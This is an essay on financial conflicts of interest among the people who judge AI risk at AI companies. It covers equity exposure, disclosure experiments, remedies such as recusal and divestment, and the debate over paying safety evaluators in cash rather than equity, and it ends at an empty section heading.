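# Structural remedies for financial conflicts of interest in judgments about AI risk

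## How financial interests affect judgments about AI risk

Someone responsible for a judgment has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose by what they conclude. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, the people who assess a new system's dangers often have such a conflict. Suppose an employee who runs safety tests takes most of her pay in company shares. The test results for a new model are worrying but open to more than one reading, and she has to say whether the model is safe to release. If she says no, the company loses months of sales, investors value its shares lower, and her savings shrink.

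The essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* describes financial conflicts of interest as normal in the AI industry. Nearly all staff at AI companies receive a substantial part of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a model is safe to build and release, so almost anyone whose job is to warn of danger could lose a great deal of money by doing so. The same conflict can arise outside the company. A risk evaluator is anyone whose findings inform a decision to train, release, delay or stop an AI system, including staff, board members, outside testers and government officials.

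### Equity and exposure

Equity means shares, options or other claims whose value rises and falls with a company's. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance (the exercise price), so the holder gains the difference if the market price rises above it. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share that the company delivers once the unit vests, meaning that the employee has met certain conditions, usually a period of service. Employees who leave early normally forfeit whatever has not vested, which gives the employer leverage over them, separate from their interest in the share price.

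The sums can be very large. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At the IPO price, that averages about $43.9 million before tax for each of some 5,300 employees. The cost of exercising the options reduces this only slightly, since the average exercise price was $2.91. The prospectus gives only totals, so the average doesn't show what any particular employee holds. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, reports that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of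 trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings, so more than half of their stock stayed tied to the share price after both dates, even if they wanted to sell.

The right measure of a conflict of interest is a person's exposure, not their total wealth. Exposure is the money they would lose if they made a given risk finding and the company acted on it. If an adverse finding cut Anthropic's offer price by a tenth, the average holding would fall by about $4.4 million. Exposure also depends on the form of the equity. An option to buy at $2.91 behaves almost like a share, but someone with an option to buy at $80 would lose their entire $3 gain in the same fall.

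A "no" does not always lower the share price. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). This is weak evidence about how the market would react to a tester's finding that a finished product is too dangerous to sell. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no specific security incident or concern lay behind the delay, and he announced it in an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026).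 In any case, the tester gives her verdict before the market reacts, so the influence on her comes from the fall in price she expects.

### Three routes from money to a favourable verdict

Suppose she says yes partly because of the money. This could happen in three ways, which call for different remedies.

An evaluator with a financial stake in a model may sincerely believe that it is safe. She may be engaging in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. An evaluator who does this looks for flaws in a test that went badly, accepts reassuring results without the same scrutiny, and stops looking once she feels comfortable. Her report is then honest but may still be wrong. Her wishes probably influence her more when the evidence leaves more room for interpretation. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years on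 teams preparing for AI systems smarter than people, ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe in *Principles for the AGI Race*. The ranking runs from mathematical proof at the top, through theory precise enough to estimate the risk, down to "vibes". He thinks proof is impossible for AI and that precise theory likely is too. That leaves mostly testing and argument, where an evaluator has a good deal of discretion about what counts as a failure.

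Nobody has properly measured how strongly financial interests bias the beliefs of AI evaluators, though experiments have studied motivated belief in other settings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which concerns outside bodies that would check AI companies' claims, calls for research on how conflicts affect AI evaluators, building on earlier work on auditing and professional judgment. If motivated belief matters as much among AI evaluators as it appears to elsewhere, the remedy has to come before the judgment. An evaluator who owns shares in the company has to give them up before she sees the results, or someone else has to do the judging. Penalties for lying don't address this bias, because she isn't lying. Disclosing her shares may help readers discount her report, but it doesn't change how she sees the evidence.

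She may instead conclude that the model is dangerous but write that it is safe, which is knowing misreporting. Taking away her stake removes the financial motive. Misreporting can also be countered by measures that are useless against motivated reasoning, such as letting a second reader see the raw results, punishing false statements and protecting a colleague who contradicts her.

An employee with a financial stake may also keep a doubt to herself, avoid running an awkward test, or resign without explaining why. Saunders describes an example from OpenAI, which gave departing employees agreements under which they could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company. OpenAI kept these agreements secret from current staff. Saunders points out that the company could have fired a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group, which advised on whether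 models were safe enough, and then pressured that person to sign a contract forbidding them to tell the public or the government. OpenAI later took steps to undo the arrangement, after it became known and under pressure from inside and outside the company.

The equity in that story had already vested, so switching to cash pay would have left the threat in place. A ban on such terms, legal protection for whistleblowers, or a duty to put doubts in writing would address the silence. Recusal can make silence worse if it excludes the person who knows the system best and nobody asks for their view first. Fear of legal action has a similar effect on people who hold no shares. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside evaluators who work inside a developer, recommends legal protections partly because evaluators worried about legal risk may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

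A favourable judgment about AI risk may also have no financial cause. People who already expect AI to go well may choose jobs at AI companies, and removing their financial interest would not change their views. These companies can also attract people who worry about the risks. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people worried about AI safety, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). The company has also asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to Fore in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. An employer that screens for motive in this way is trying to choose people whom the money will not sway, rather than reducing the money at stake.

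### Belief, report, decision and trust

A remedy may change what a person thinks, what they say, what the organisation does, or whether outsiders believe it. These effects are easy to confuse because they all occur together when a remedy works well, but often a remedy produces only some of them.

If the company starts paying the tester in cash and she sells her shares, her report may become franker that same week because candour now puts less of her money at risk, but her beliefs may not change. Saunders doubts that anyone who has spent years building a system and working on its safety can think critically about the harm it might do, and his doubt goes beyond money. A franker report may also have no effect on the company's decision. Under the OpenAI framework he describes, the chief executive remained the main decision maker and could override the Safety Advisory Group. Removing the members'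 equity might have improved their advice, but the chief executive could still have overridden it. An outside body with the power to block a release can change the decision without changing anyone's beliefs inside the company.

A conflict of interest can damage trust in a decision even when there is no evidence that it affected the decision, as courts have long recognized. In *R v Sussex Justices*, an English case of 1923, the clerk to a bench of magistrates belonged to a law firm that was acting against the defendant in a related civil claim. He withdrew with the magistrates when they went to consider their verdict, though they said they never consulted him. The higher court still quashed the conviction because the arrangement gave onlookers reason to doubt that the verdict was impartial. It identified no mistaken belief or wrong verdict, but protected the appearance of impartiality for its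 own sake.

AI companies' findings also need to be credible to outsiders. The public can't rerun the tests, and regulators and customers mostly can't either, so they have to decide whether to rely on someone else's word. If nobody believes a correct warning, it won't prevent any harm, and if nobody believes a correct reassurance, a government may restrict something harmless. A remedy that only increases trust is therefore still useful, but it can lead people to trust an evaluator more than they should. For example, outsiders may worry less once she has sold her shares, even though her loyalty to the project still affects her judgment.

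Rules about money will not settle every grievance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect a majority of the board and whose trustees are meant to be financially disinterested. Yet Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on having AI build more powerful AI by itself, which having trustees without equity would not achieve.

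### The remedies in order of strength

Saunders's first principle, written in 2024, is an early statement from inside the field of what a remedy should aim for. It applies to what he calls high-risk decisions, those where there are reasonable arguments that one of the options carries some risk of disaster. Under it, such decisions should rest on the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At a minimum, people without a conflict of interest should take part, so that the choice is not left only to those with "vast amounts of money and/or power at stake". This minimum is modest because it does not require people with a conflict to withdraw.

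The available remedies run from weaker than that to a good deal stronger:

1. Disclosure. The evaluator tells others about the holding, keeps it, and goes on judging.
2. Recusal. The evaluator keeps the holding or tie but takes no part in decisions that touch it. A waiver, meaning official permission to take part despite a conflict, lifts the restriction.
3. Pledges. The holder promises to give equity away, usually to charity, and stays in the decision. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of theirs, as Fore reports.
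4. Divestment. The holder sells or gives away the holding that creates the conflict.
5. Equity-free roles. The terms of the post require whoever fills it to be financially disinterested, which means holding no equity in the company judged and receiving no pay tied to its results.
6. Judgment by outsiders. An independent panel, an auditor or a public body makes the finding.

This order is approximate. Recusal, if people follow it, removes the conflicted person from the decision entirely, which a pledge does not. An outside auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can drop next year may have more to gain from a favorable verdict than an insider who has sold all their shares.

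The strongest remedies on the list also face a shortage of eligible experts, because many experts on the most advanced AI systems hold equity in the companies that build them, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. It proposes stricter rules for people with more influence over an audit: a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the audited company, while everyone else on the audit should disclose their holdings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly rejects a blanket exclusion of anyone with past connections to a developer as probably impractical and undesirable. It asks evaluators to disclose and manage their conflicts and to avoid payments that depend on the outcome. Holding the lead auditor to a stricter rule seems a sensible use of scarce experts, provided the lead auditor controls the verdict, but the rule applies to the wrong person if junior staff choose which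 tests to run.

### Interests that favour alarm

Financial interests can also bias people towards judging AI to be dangerous. A researcher's grants may depend on funders continuing to fear a danger, and a public figure may have staked a reputation on predicting it. An evaluator who has shorted a company's shares, by borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less, could profit from finding that the company's AI is unsafe.

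*AI Security Priorities* (2026) openly discloses a financial conflict of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing and evaluation to AI companies and governments, and two of them co-founded it and hold equity. They acknowledge that several of the paper's recommendations, including new protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies, could expand the market for Irregular's services. Their advice may well be right, but their financial interest gives readers reason to treat it with care.

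Rules on conflicts of interest therefore have to cover any financial stake in a judgment about AI risk, whichever conclusion the stake favours. A rule that banned shares but ignored short positions would replace one bias with another. It would also rest on a guess about how shares bias their holders. Shares now favour release, but they would favour delay if investors came to reward caution. Rules on financial conflicts also don't address evaluators' political and ideological conflicts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats these as harder to identify and contain than financial conflicts, which disclosure and recusal can manage.

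Even if false reassurance about AI is much worse than a false alarm, letting people with a financial stake in a "no" judge the risk would add an unknown amount of caution that nobody had agreed to, on top of whatever the release standard already requires. A company or regulator can instead write the extra caution openly into that standard, by setting how much evidence a release needs. Saunders, for example, fears the consequences of acting more than those of not acting where a failure would be unrecoverable, and suggests that the benefits of a risky step should perhaps exceed its downsides tenfold before anyone takes it.

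## Finding, measuring and disclosing a conflict

An organisation is better able to find its conflicts of interest if it starts with its decisions, then identifies the people who influence them, and only then looks at those people's financial interests. Starting by asking everyone what they own produces a long list of holdings with no way to tell which of them matter.

### Making the inventory

The list of decisions should cover every choice that depends on a judgment about risk. This includes obvious ones, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or withdrawing it after an incident, and ones that look purely technical, such as which dangers to test for or what score counts as a failure. If an engineer sets a lenient pass mark months before the meeting about a release, the people at that meeting may have little left to decide.

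The list of decisions should include the names of the people who influence each one, including whoever drafts the report, briefs the board, signs the decision or can overrule it. Formal authority is only a starting point for identifying them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the filing shows who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would still hold if the company missed a revenue target. If a finance director could pressure the person who can pause a release, the finance director should be listed too.

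The last step is to record what each of these people stands to gain or lose. Shares and options are the easiest to record, but the entry for an option needs to include its exercise price. Unvested grants need a separate entry with their vesting dates, since someone with a large grant due to vest in March has a reason to avoid a quarrel before then. A spouse's holdings count as well, since the couple shares any loss.

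Funds are harder to classify. The *Conflict of Interest Policy Summary* from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, excludes index funds and mutual funds but covers individual stocks and even bets on the prediction market PredictIt. That seems reasonable for people who decide on grants, but for people who decide on AI releases, a fund made up mostly of AI companies and chipmakers is closer to a shareholding, and the inventory should include it.

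An evaluator's employer may also have something at stake. A university may rely on an AI company for research money, and an outside director may run a firm that buys the company's models, as some OpenAI directors have done. Non-cash support is easy to overlook. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses significant free access to the companies' models, which it acknowledges publicly.

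Expected future jobs leave little to record, but people can list applications, offers and serious conversations with recruiters. A government tester who hopes to join an AI company next year may have a bigger stake in pleasing it than a colleague who owns a few of its shares. People should also list any salary at risk, even if they have no equity, and any bonus that depends on a launch.

### Estimating exposure

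A long inventory needs sorting. One way is to give each holding a rough score:

**weighted exposure = value held × expected fall in value × influence**

The person's exposure is the product of the first two terms, with the expected fall written as a fraction of the holding's value. Influence is the difference their verdict makes to the chance of the company acting. If the company has a 70% chance of delaying a release when an evaluator calls the model unsafe, and a 20% chance when she calls it safe, her influence is 0.5. The weighted figure is then the amount she can expect to save by calling the model safe instead of unsafe.

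The numbers below are invented, and chosen to be round.

| Person | Holding | Value held | Expected fall | Exposure | Influence | Weighted exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff evaluator | Company shares and unvested grants | $4 million | 10% | $400,000 | 0.5 | $200,000 |
| Founder | Company shares | $2 billion | 10% | $200 million | 0.8 | $160 million |
| Outside director | Shares in her own firm, a customer | $100 million | 1% | $1 million | 0.1 | $100,000 |
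| Academic adviser | Index fund | $1 million | 0.5% | $5,000 | 0.2 | $1,000 |

The founder ranks first whether or not influence is counted, though the table includes any shares he has pledged to charity at full value, which some would dispute. The director ranks second on exposure alone, with two and a half times as much at stake as the evaluator. When influence is included, the evaluator ranks above her, because the director has one vote among many while the evaluator writes the report that everyone reads. A company that ranked people only by the size of their holdings would wrongly look at the director before the evaluator.

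The formula also helps in choosing a remedy. Divestment reduces the value held to zero, and recusal is supposed to do the same to influence. Suppose the founder recuses himself but keeps an influence of 0.01, perhaps because his colleagues know what he wants. His weighted exposure is still $2 million, ten times the evaluator's, so recusal has to be almost perfect for a holding that large.

These scores can separate thousands of dollars from millions, but they are too rough to settle close cases. If the company's shares fell by 5% instead of 10%, the evaluator and the director would have equal scores. The shares might even rise, as Anthropic's did when it delayed a training run. Someone still has to choose the level below which a holding doesn't matter, and ethics laws for judges and officials set very different levels.

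The formula also leaves out the risk of retaliation. It counts only what the evaluator would lose if the company acted on her finding, but a manager could dismiss her for writing it even if nobody acts. If $2 million of her equity is unvested and she puts the chance of dismissal at 10%, her expected loss rises by $200,000, which doubles her score. A junior tester with almost no influence would score close to zero but might have the most to fear from retaliation.

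The same amount of money also matters more to some people than to others. The founder would still be a billionaire after losing $200 million, while $400,000 might be the evaluator's house deposit. The formula also leaves out losses from a wrong "yes". A shareholder can lose heavily if a model she approved causes a scandal, which gives her some reason to be careful, though less when most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Some pressures, such as friendship with the team that built the model, have no market value.

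### What happens when advisers disclose

Once an organisation has an inventory of conflicts, the easiest remedy is to disclose it to the people who rely on the judgment, but this is also the weakest. Disclosure can help only if readers discount the advice by about the right amount, or if the adviser behaves better because readers know about the conflict.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both possibilities with jars of coins. They divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. The estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed how much money it held, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that the values lay between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for the estimator to read.

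Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For about half of these advisers, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed the conflict to the estimator. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title, the jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator not told | Adviser gains from high guesses, estimator told |
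|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. The conflicted advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about their incentive. Their suggestions rose by $4, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more, and that extra discount was small enough to be due to chance. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly the true value, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to underestimate jars of coins. Individual guesses were further off than without disclosure, and the estimators earned less.

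Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is moral licensing, where a person who has given a warning feels free to act more selfishly. The other is strategic exaggeration, where an adviser inflates the advice because they expect the listener to discount it. An AI evaluator could do either. She might write a more favourable summary because the first page already lists her shares, and feel entirely honest.

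A second experiment fixed some of the first one's weaknesses. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of real houses from detailed information and kept the same partner for four rounds. The advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. Those with no conflict suggested about $204,500 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those with a disclosed one $255,394. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly. A later direct replication also found that disclosure increased the bias in the advice, though the harm to listeners was harder to detect. In a passage reproduced in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, the original researchers call the jar experiment stylised and reject the idea that disclosure always hurts the people who receive advice.

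*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial of disclosure to expert reviewers at a medical journal, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures gave the papers an average rating of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. Among papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the average was 2.96 with the disclosure and 2.85 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewers may have been right not to adjust their ratings, since a conflicted author can write a good paper. But they also said they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it, and the trial found no sign that they did.

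Disclosure can make advice harder to refuse. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry in which a man offered passengers who completed a survey either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% took the ticket, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, passengers trusted him less, yet 42% took it. They didn't want to imply that he was biased or cost him his bonus. Board members who have worked with an evaluator for years could feel the same awkwardness.

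That pressure is fairly easy to reduce. In one of Sah's other experiments, 84% of people followed plainly bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when they learned of it from someone else. In another, the share who followed the advice fell from 88% to 50% when people could change their minds after the adviser had left. An AI company could copy both arrangements by having a compliance officer circulate the evaluator's interests before the meeting and having the board decide after the evaluator leaves.

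Removing the pressure does not guarantee that readers will use the information. Sah and her colleagues worked with the Cleveland Clinic to mail patients a letter before their appointments, disclosing their doctor's industry ties worth $20,000 or more. The trial covered just over 1,900 patients. Of those meant to receive the letter, 57% knew about their doctor's ties afterwards, but they trusted the doctor as much as the control group did and kept their appointments at the same rate.

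### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works much better on people who can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers tell a partner, who could see only a corner of a large grid, how many of its dots were filled in. In the first experiment, the advisers could not avoid a payment scheme that rewarded high guesses. Disclosure backfired as before, and they overstated the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 when the conflict was not disclosed.

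In the next experiment, 101 advisers could choose to earn $5 if their partner guessed accurately or $10 if the partner guessed at least 100 dots too high. When the choice would stay secret, 63% took the conflicted scheme, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when it was secret, 23% when disclosure was optional and 16% when it was compulsory.

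This is the best argument for disclosure, but it depends on the adviser having a choice. In the second experiment, disclosure made no significant difference to the advice of people who still chose the conflicted scheme. An evaluator whose employer pays everyone partly in equity has no such choice. If the company also offers the same pay in cash, knowing that her shareholding would be published beside her verdict might persuade her to take the cash. Sah adds that people are more likely to avoid a conflict if they know, when deciding whether to accept it, that they will have to disclose it.

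The effect of disclosure may also depend on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often put clients first. Among ordinary participants playing advisers, it tended to increase bias in financial settings and reduce it in medical ones. AI evaluation is a young profession, and it isn't obvious whether disclosure would remind evaluators to be cautious on the public's behalf or loyal to a team with a launch deadline.

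Other experiments that favoured disclosure used advisers who were easy to catch. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback exposed a bad suggestion as a lie. In Church and Kuang's work, the system punished every bad adviser whom the listener chose to sanction. Cain and Banker argue that real conflicts mostly produce unintentional bias in grey areas, where an adviser can sincerely believe the convenient answer. Much of the evidence about AI risk falls in such grey areas. Disclosure may therefore work better against an evaluator who misreports a clear result, especially if someone else can check the raw data, than against one who persuades herself that a generous reading is correct.

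Disclosure is also more useful when readers can get advice from someone without the conflict. The law professor Robertson found that a disclosure mandate improved laypeople's decisions when unbiased advisers were also available. A board that learns of its evaluator's $4 million stake can act on that knowledge if it can get a second opinion from someone with no stake.

### What a disclosure form needs

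A usable form lets the reader work out the exposure. For each interest, it should have space for:

- the company concerned, the type of interest, and whether it belongs to the evaluator, a relative or an employer
- the amount, in dollars or a narrow band, with the exercise price of any options
- the dates when the interest began, vests or ends, and when the evaluator last updated the entry
- the decisions on the organisation's list that could change its value, and in which direction
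- the name of the reviewer, what they decided and when

The most common sign of a bad disclosure form is that it has no question about amounts. More than 5,400 medical journals use a standard form that covers the previous 36 months and lists many examples, from patents to stock options. Authors who answer yes describe the conflict in an open text box. The questions that John and colleagues reproduce don't include a specific request for a sum, so a $500 lecture fee can look much the same as a $5 million shareholding.

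A checklist published with *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) has the right breadth for AI. It covers funding, free computing, access to models, past jobs, shares, and relatives who work for companies with an interest in language models, whether or not the authors think these affected the work. One answer also shows why it helps to state the amount. A Swiss public grant paid about $70 for access to the models, a sum too small to raise doubt about the findings.

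The vaguest disclosures reveal nothing because they cover every possibility. Cain quotes a notice from the broker Charles Schwab that the firm, its staff or its consultants "may have" positions in the companies its research mentions. He and Moore tested a similar warning on 112 students, who had to estimate quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. The students' answers still followed the suggestion. More specific warnings, which included the direction of the bias, had no significant effect either, so clearer wording is not enough by itself.

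Disclosure forms need dates because holdings change. Without a date, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator owned the shares when she made the judgment or had sold them the year before. Open Philanthropy requires staff who investigate grants to update their lists of conflicts at least once a year, and encourages them to add new ones as they arise.

A disclosure form may go unread if nobody is assigned to review it. At Open Philanthropy, the legal team reads the disclosures and decides what each conflict requires, which can range from telling the other people who approve the grant to full recusal. The reviewer can have a conflict too. In an experiment by Bruton and Sacco, people who reviewed others' financial disclosures tended to be swayed by their own interests or their institution's. A company lawyer who owns a lot of company stock is therefore a poor choice to decide whether an evaluator's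 shares matter.

Reviewers may also need a specific question to answer. When RAND, a research institute, reviewed *AI Security Priorities*, whose authors had disclosed their stake in a security firm, it gave the reviewers the full disclosure. It asked them whether the paper's methods could favour the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. RAND cited research suggesting that reviewers examine a paper more closely when they know its authors' conflicts. The medical journal trial found no such effect on ratings, but it gave reviewers only the disclosures, with no specific questions. One of Sah's experiments gives some reason to think that questions help. A sponsored blog post became less persuasive when readers had to write down their thoughts about the sponsorship, though it was often no less persuasive than the same post with no disclosure.

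Even a good disclosure form depends on people filling it in. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that about half of the papers it studied had ties to industry, but only a fifth of all the papers disclosed any. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that most scientists know they should report payments and stocks but disagree about whether to declare past funding, collaboration or special access to data. It recommends auditing past disclosures and penalising omissions. An AI company can do part of this auditing from its own records, which list every grant of its equity. For everything else, it needs people to err on the side of disclosing too much. Open Philanthropy's policy is that nobody suffers for over-disclosing, but failing to disclose may count as a performance issue.

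## Paying safety evaluators without equity

An evaluator whose employer pays everyone partly in shares can't avoid a conflict of interest. In his September 2024 essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, asks AI companies to pay cash to the people who judge whether a model is safe to build and release. Scholl thinks the companies neglected this much more basic measure while early debates about AI safety dealt with elaborate technical schemes.

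A company that adopted the proposal would have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Scholl had in mind a group much smaller than the whole staff, most obviously company leaders and safety staff. Leaders are the difficult case because they tend to own the most equity and make the final decision. One reader of the essay would have preferred to remove equity from all technical, policy and strategy staff, so that many more people could assess the evidence without a financial stake.

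A cash salary doesn't protect an evaluator from dismissal, but its value doesn't depend on what investors think of the next release.

### When a warning costs the person who gives it

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had already suggested something similar to various people, replied with the strongest objection he knew. If an evaluator owns as much equity as her colleagues, a warning from her will lose her money, so they have reason to think she means it. Equal treatment also keeps her part of the group, and colleagues may respect an expensive decision more when it comes from a fellow member.

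An invented example illustrates the signal's value. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. An evaluator on a cash salary flags 90 of them, along with 90 safe ones. An evaluator with shares warns only when she is very sure, so she flags 60 of the dangerous models and 18 of the safe ones.

| | Cash salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Dangerous models missed | 10 | 40 |
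| Chance that a given warning is correct | 50% | 77% |

The shareholder's warnings are more likely to be correct because she keeps more of her doubts to herself. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how the executives respond to warnings. If they act only on warnings that are at least 60% likely to be correct, they will ignore the evaluator on a cash salary, while the shareholder will stop 60 dangerous models. If they act on every warning, the evaluator on a cash salary will stop 90, but with 72 more false alarms than the shareholder. Greenblatt also thought the key question was how much of the problem comes from evaluators failing to raise the alarm and how much from the rest of the company failing to take it seriously.

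The evaluator on a cash salary could also rate her confidence in each warning. The executives could then pick out her strongest warnings and still see the others. This would work only if they trusted her ratings, and they might not if they suspected she wanted to stop the project anyway.

Another reader rejected the objection. In that reader's view, an evaluator should estimate the risk and the company should then take steps it had fixed in advance, so the process is broken if the outcome depends on how loyal she seems or how much the warning costs her. Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect companies to have a process that worked properly. He still concluded that they should ideally pay risk evaluators in cash. He would accept equity if he were confident that all the evaluators were incorruptible and completely altruistic, although a warning from people who don't care about money is a weaker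 signal.

Jacob Coxon gave the public a costly signal when he resigned from Anthropic over safety in 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and said he had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up the equity helps answer the common suspicion that AI staff talk about extinction because it is good for business. It probably doesn't explain the attention he got, since his resignation post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported the lost equity. He could also send this signal only once, by leaving, while an evaluator who has never held equity can offer outsiders similar reassurance and keep working. Inside the company, an evaluator who does hold equity may be more persuasive, because she can tell her colleagues that a costly decision will hurt her too.

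### Accepting equity for now

In November 2025 Scholl put his question to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a new recruit to Anthropic, asking why he was comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith (2025) had explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was taking a job helping to design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. He had also estimated at least a 10% chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic destroys humanity's future.

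Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real. Equity could bias his reading of the evidence, and even if he read it correctly, the best choice for a shareholder might not be the best one for the world. He thought refusing the equity would remove much of the problem, but it was too much money to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about security, helping his family, funding his own projects and being free to choose later jobs. He decided to accept it for now while he kept thinking, and to give it up later if his role or his view of the downsides changed.

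The longer he waits, the more equity vests and the more expensive it becomes to give up. He will have a financial stake in deciding whether to give it up. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, which helps a little.

Carlsmith also separated four policies that people tend to run together:

1. Nobody at an AI company holds equity, and everyone receives cash instead.
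2. Only safety staff receive cash, and their total pay stays comparable with everyone else's.
3. Safety staff earn substantially less than other staff.
4. Companies change nothing, but safety staff come under informal pressure to refuse their equity and take a very large pay cut.

He pointed out that lower pay for safety staff would put off strong researchers who care about both safety and money. Scholl's essay proposes equal pay in cash, whereas Carlsmith seems to have faced a choice between equity and a large pay cut. Most of his reasons for accepting equity would be much weaker if Anthropic offered an equal sum in cash, because cash can also support a family or go to charity. His decision is therefore poor evidence about whether evaluators would accept Scholl's terms.

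### Are shares a minor influence?

Another Anthropic employee with equity gave a different defense of holding it. They thought social and professional surroundings distort judgment far more than shares do, and guessed that a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco has easily ten times the effect. They had argued inside the company for commercially costly measures and hadn't noticed their equity influencing them. They also thought someone driven by money would put much more effort into reducing their taxes than they themselves did.

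A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. This is a strong reply because people usually don't notice their own motivated reasoning. Employees would report feeling no influence whether or not their shares had biased them, so such a report is very little evidence either way. The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably doubt the claim. The point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns behaviour, but someone can be careless about tax and still prefer the reassuring reading of an ambiguous test.

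Surveys of internal auditors, who check their own employer's accounts and controls, also have the weakness of relying on self-reports. The Journal of Accountancy's *Internal auditors’ job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (2014) describes a survey of 1,600 internal auditors. Those with bonuses based on profit or revenue reported more loyalty to their employers and no loss of objectivity, but auditors who had become less objective might well say the same. Schneider (2003) looked at reporting behaviour and found that pay tied to the share price could make internal auditors more lenient about accounting violations. It did not find this effect for auditors who owned shares directly or whose pay depended on earnings, so the evidence is mixed.

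The employee may still be right that other influences are larger. In a survey of 494 North American heads of internal audit, reported by the Journal of Accountancy, more than half said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% said they had been directed at least once to avoid audit work in high-risk areas. Paying safety evaluators in cash would not prevent such instructions.

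A company can change an evaluator's pay by changing her contract, but nobody knows how to change who her friends are. Even if shares cause only a tenth of the bias, removing that tenth may be worth the money. Equity and social pressure also push in the same direction when the colleagues who want to release a model are all shareholders. One commentator in the discussion sensibly proposed refusing the equity and also making an explicit plan for the social pressure.

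### What cash would cost

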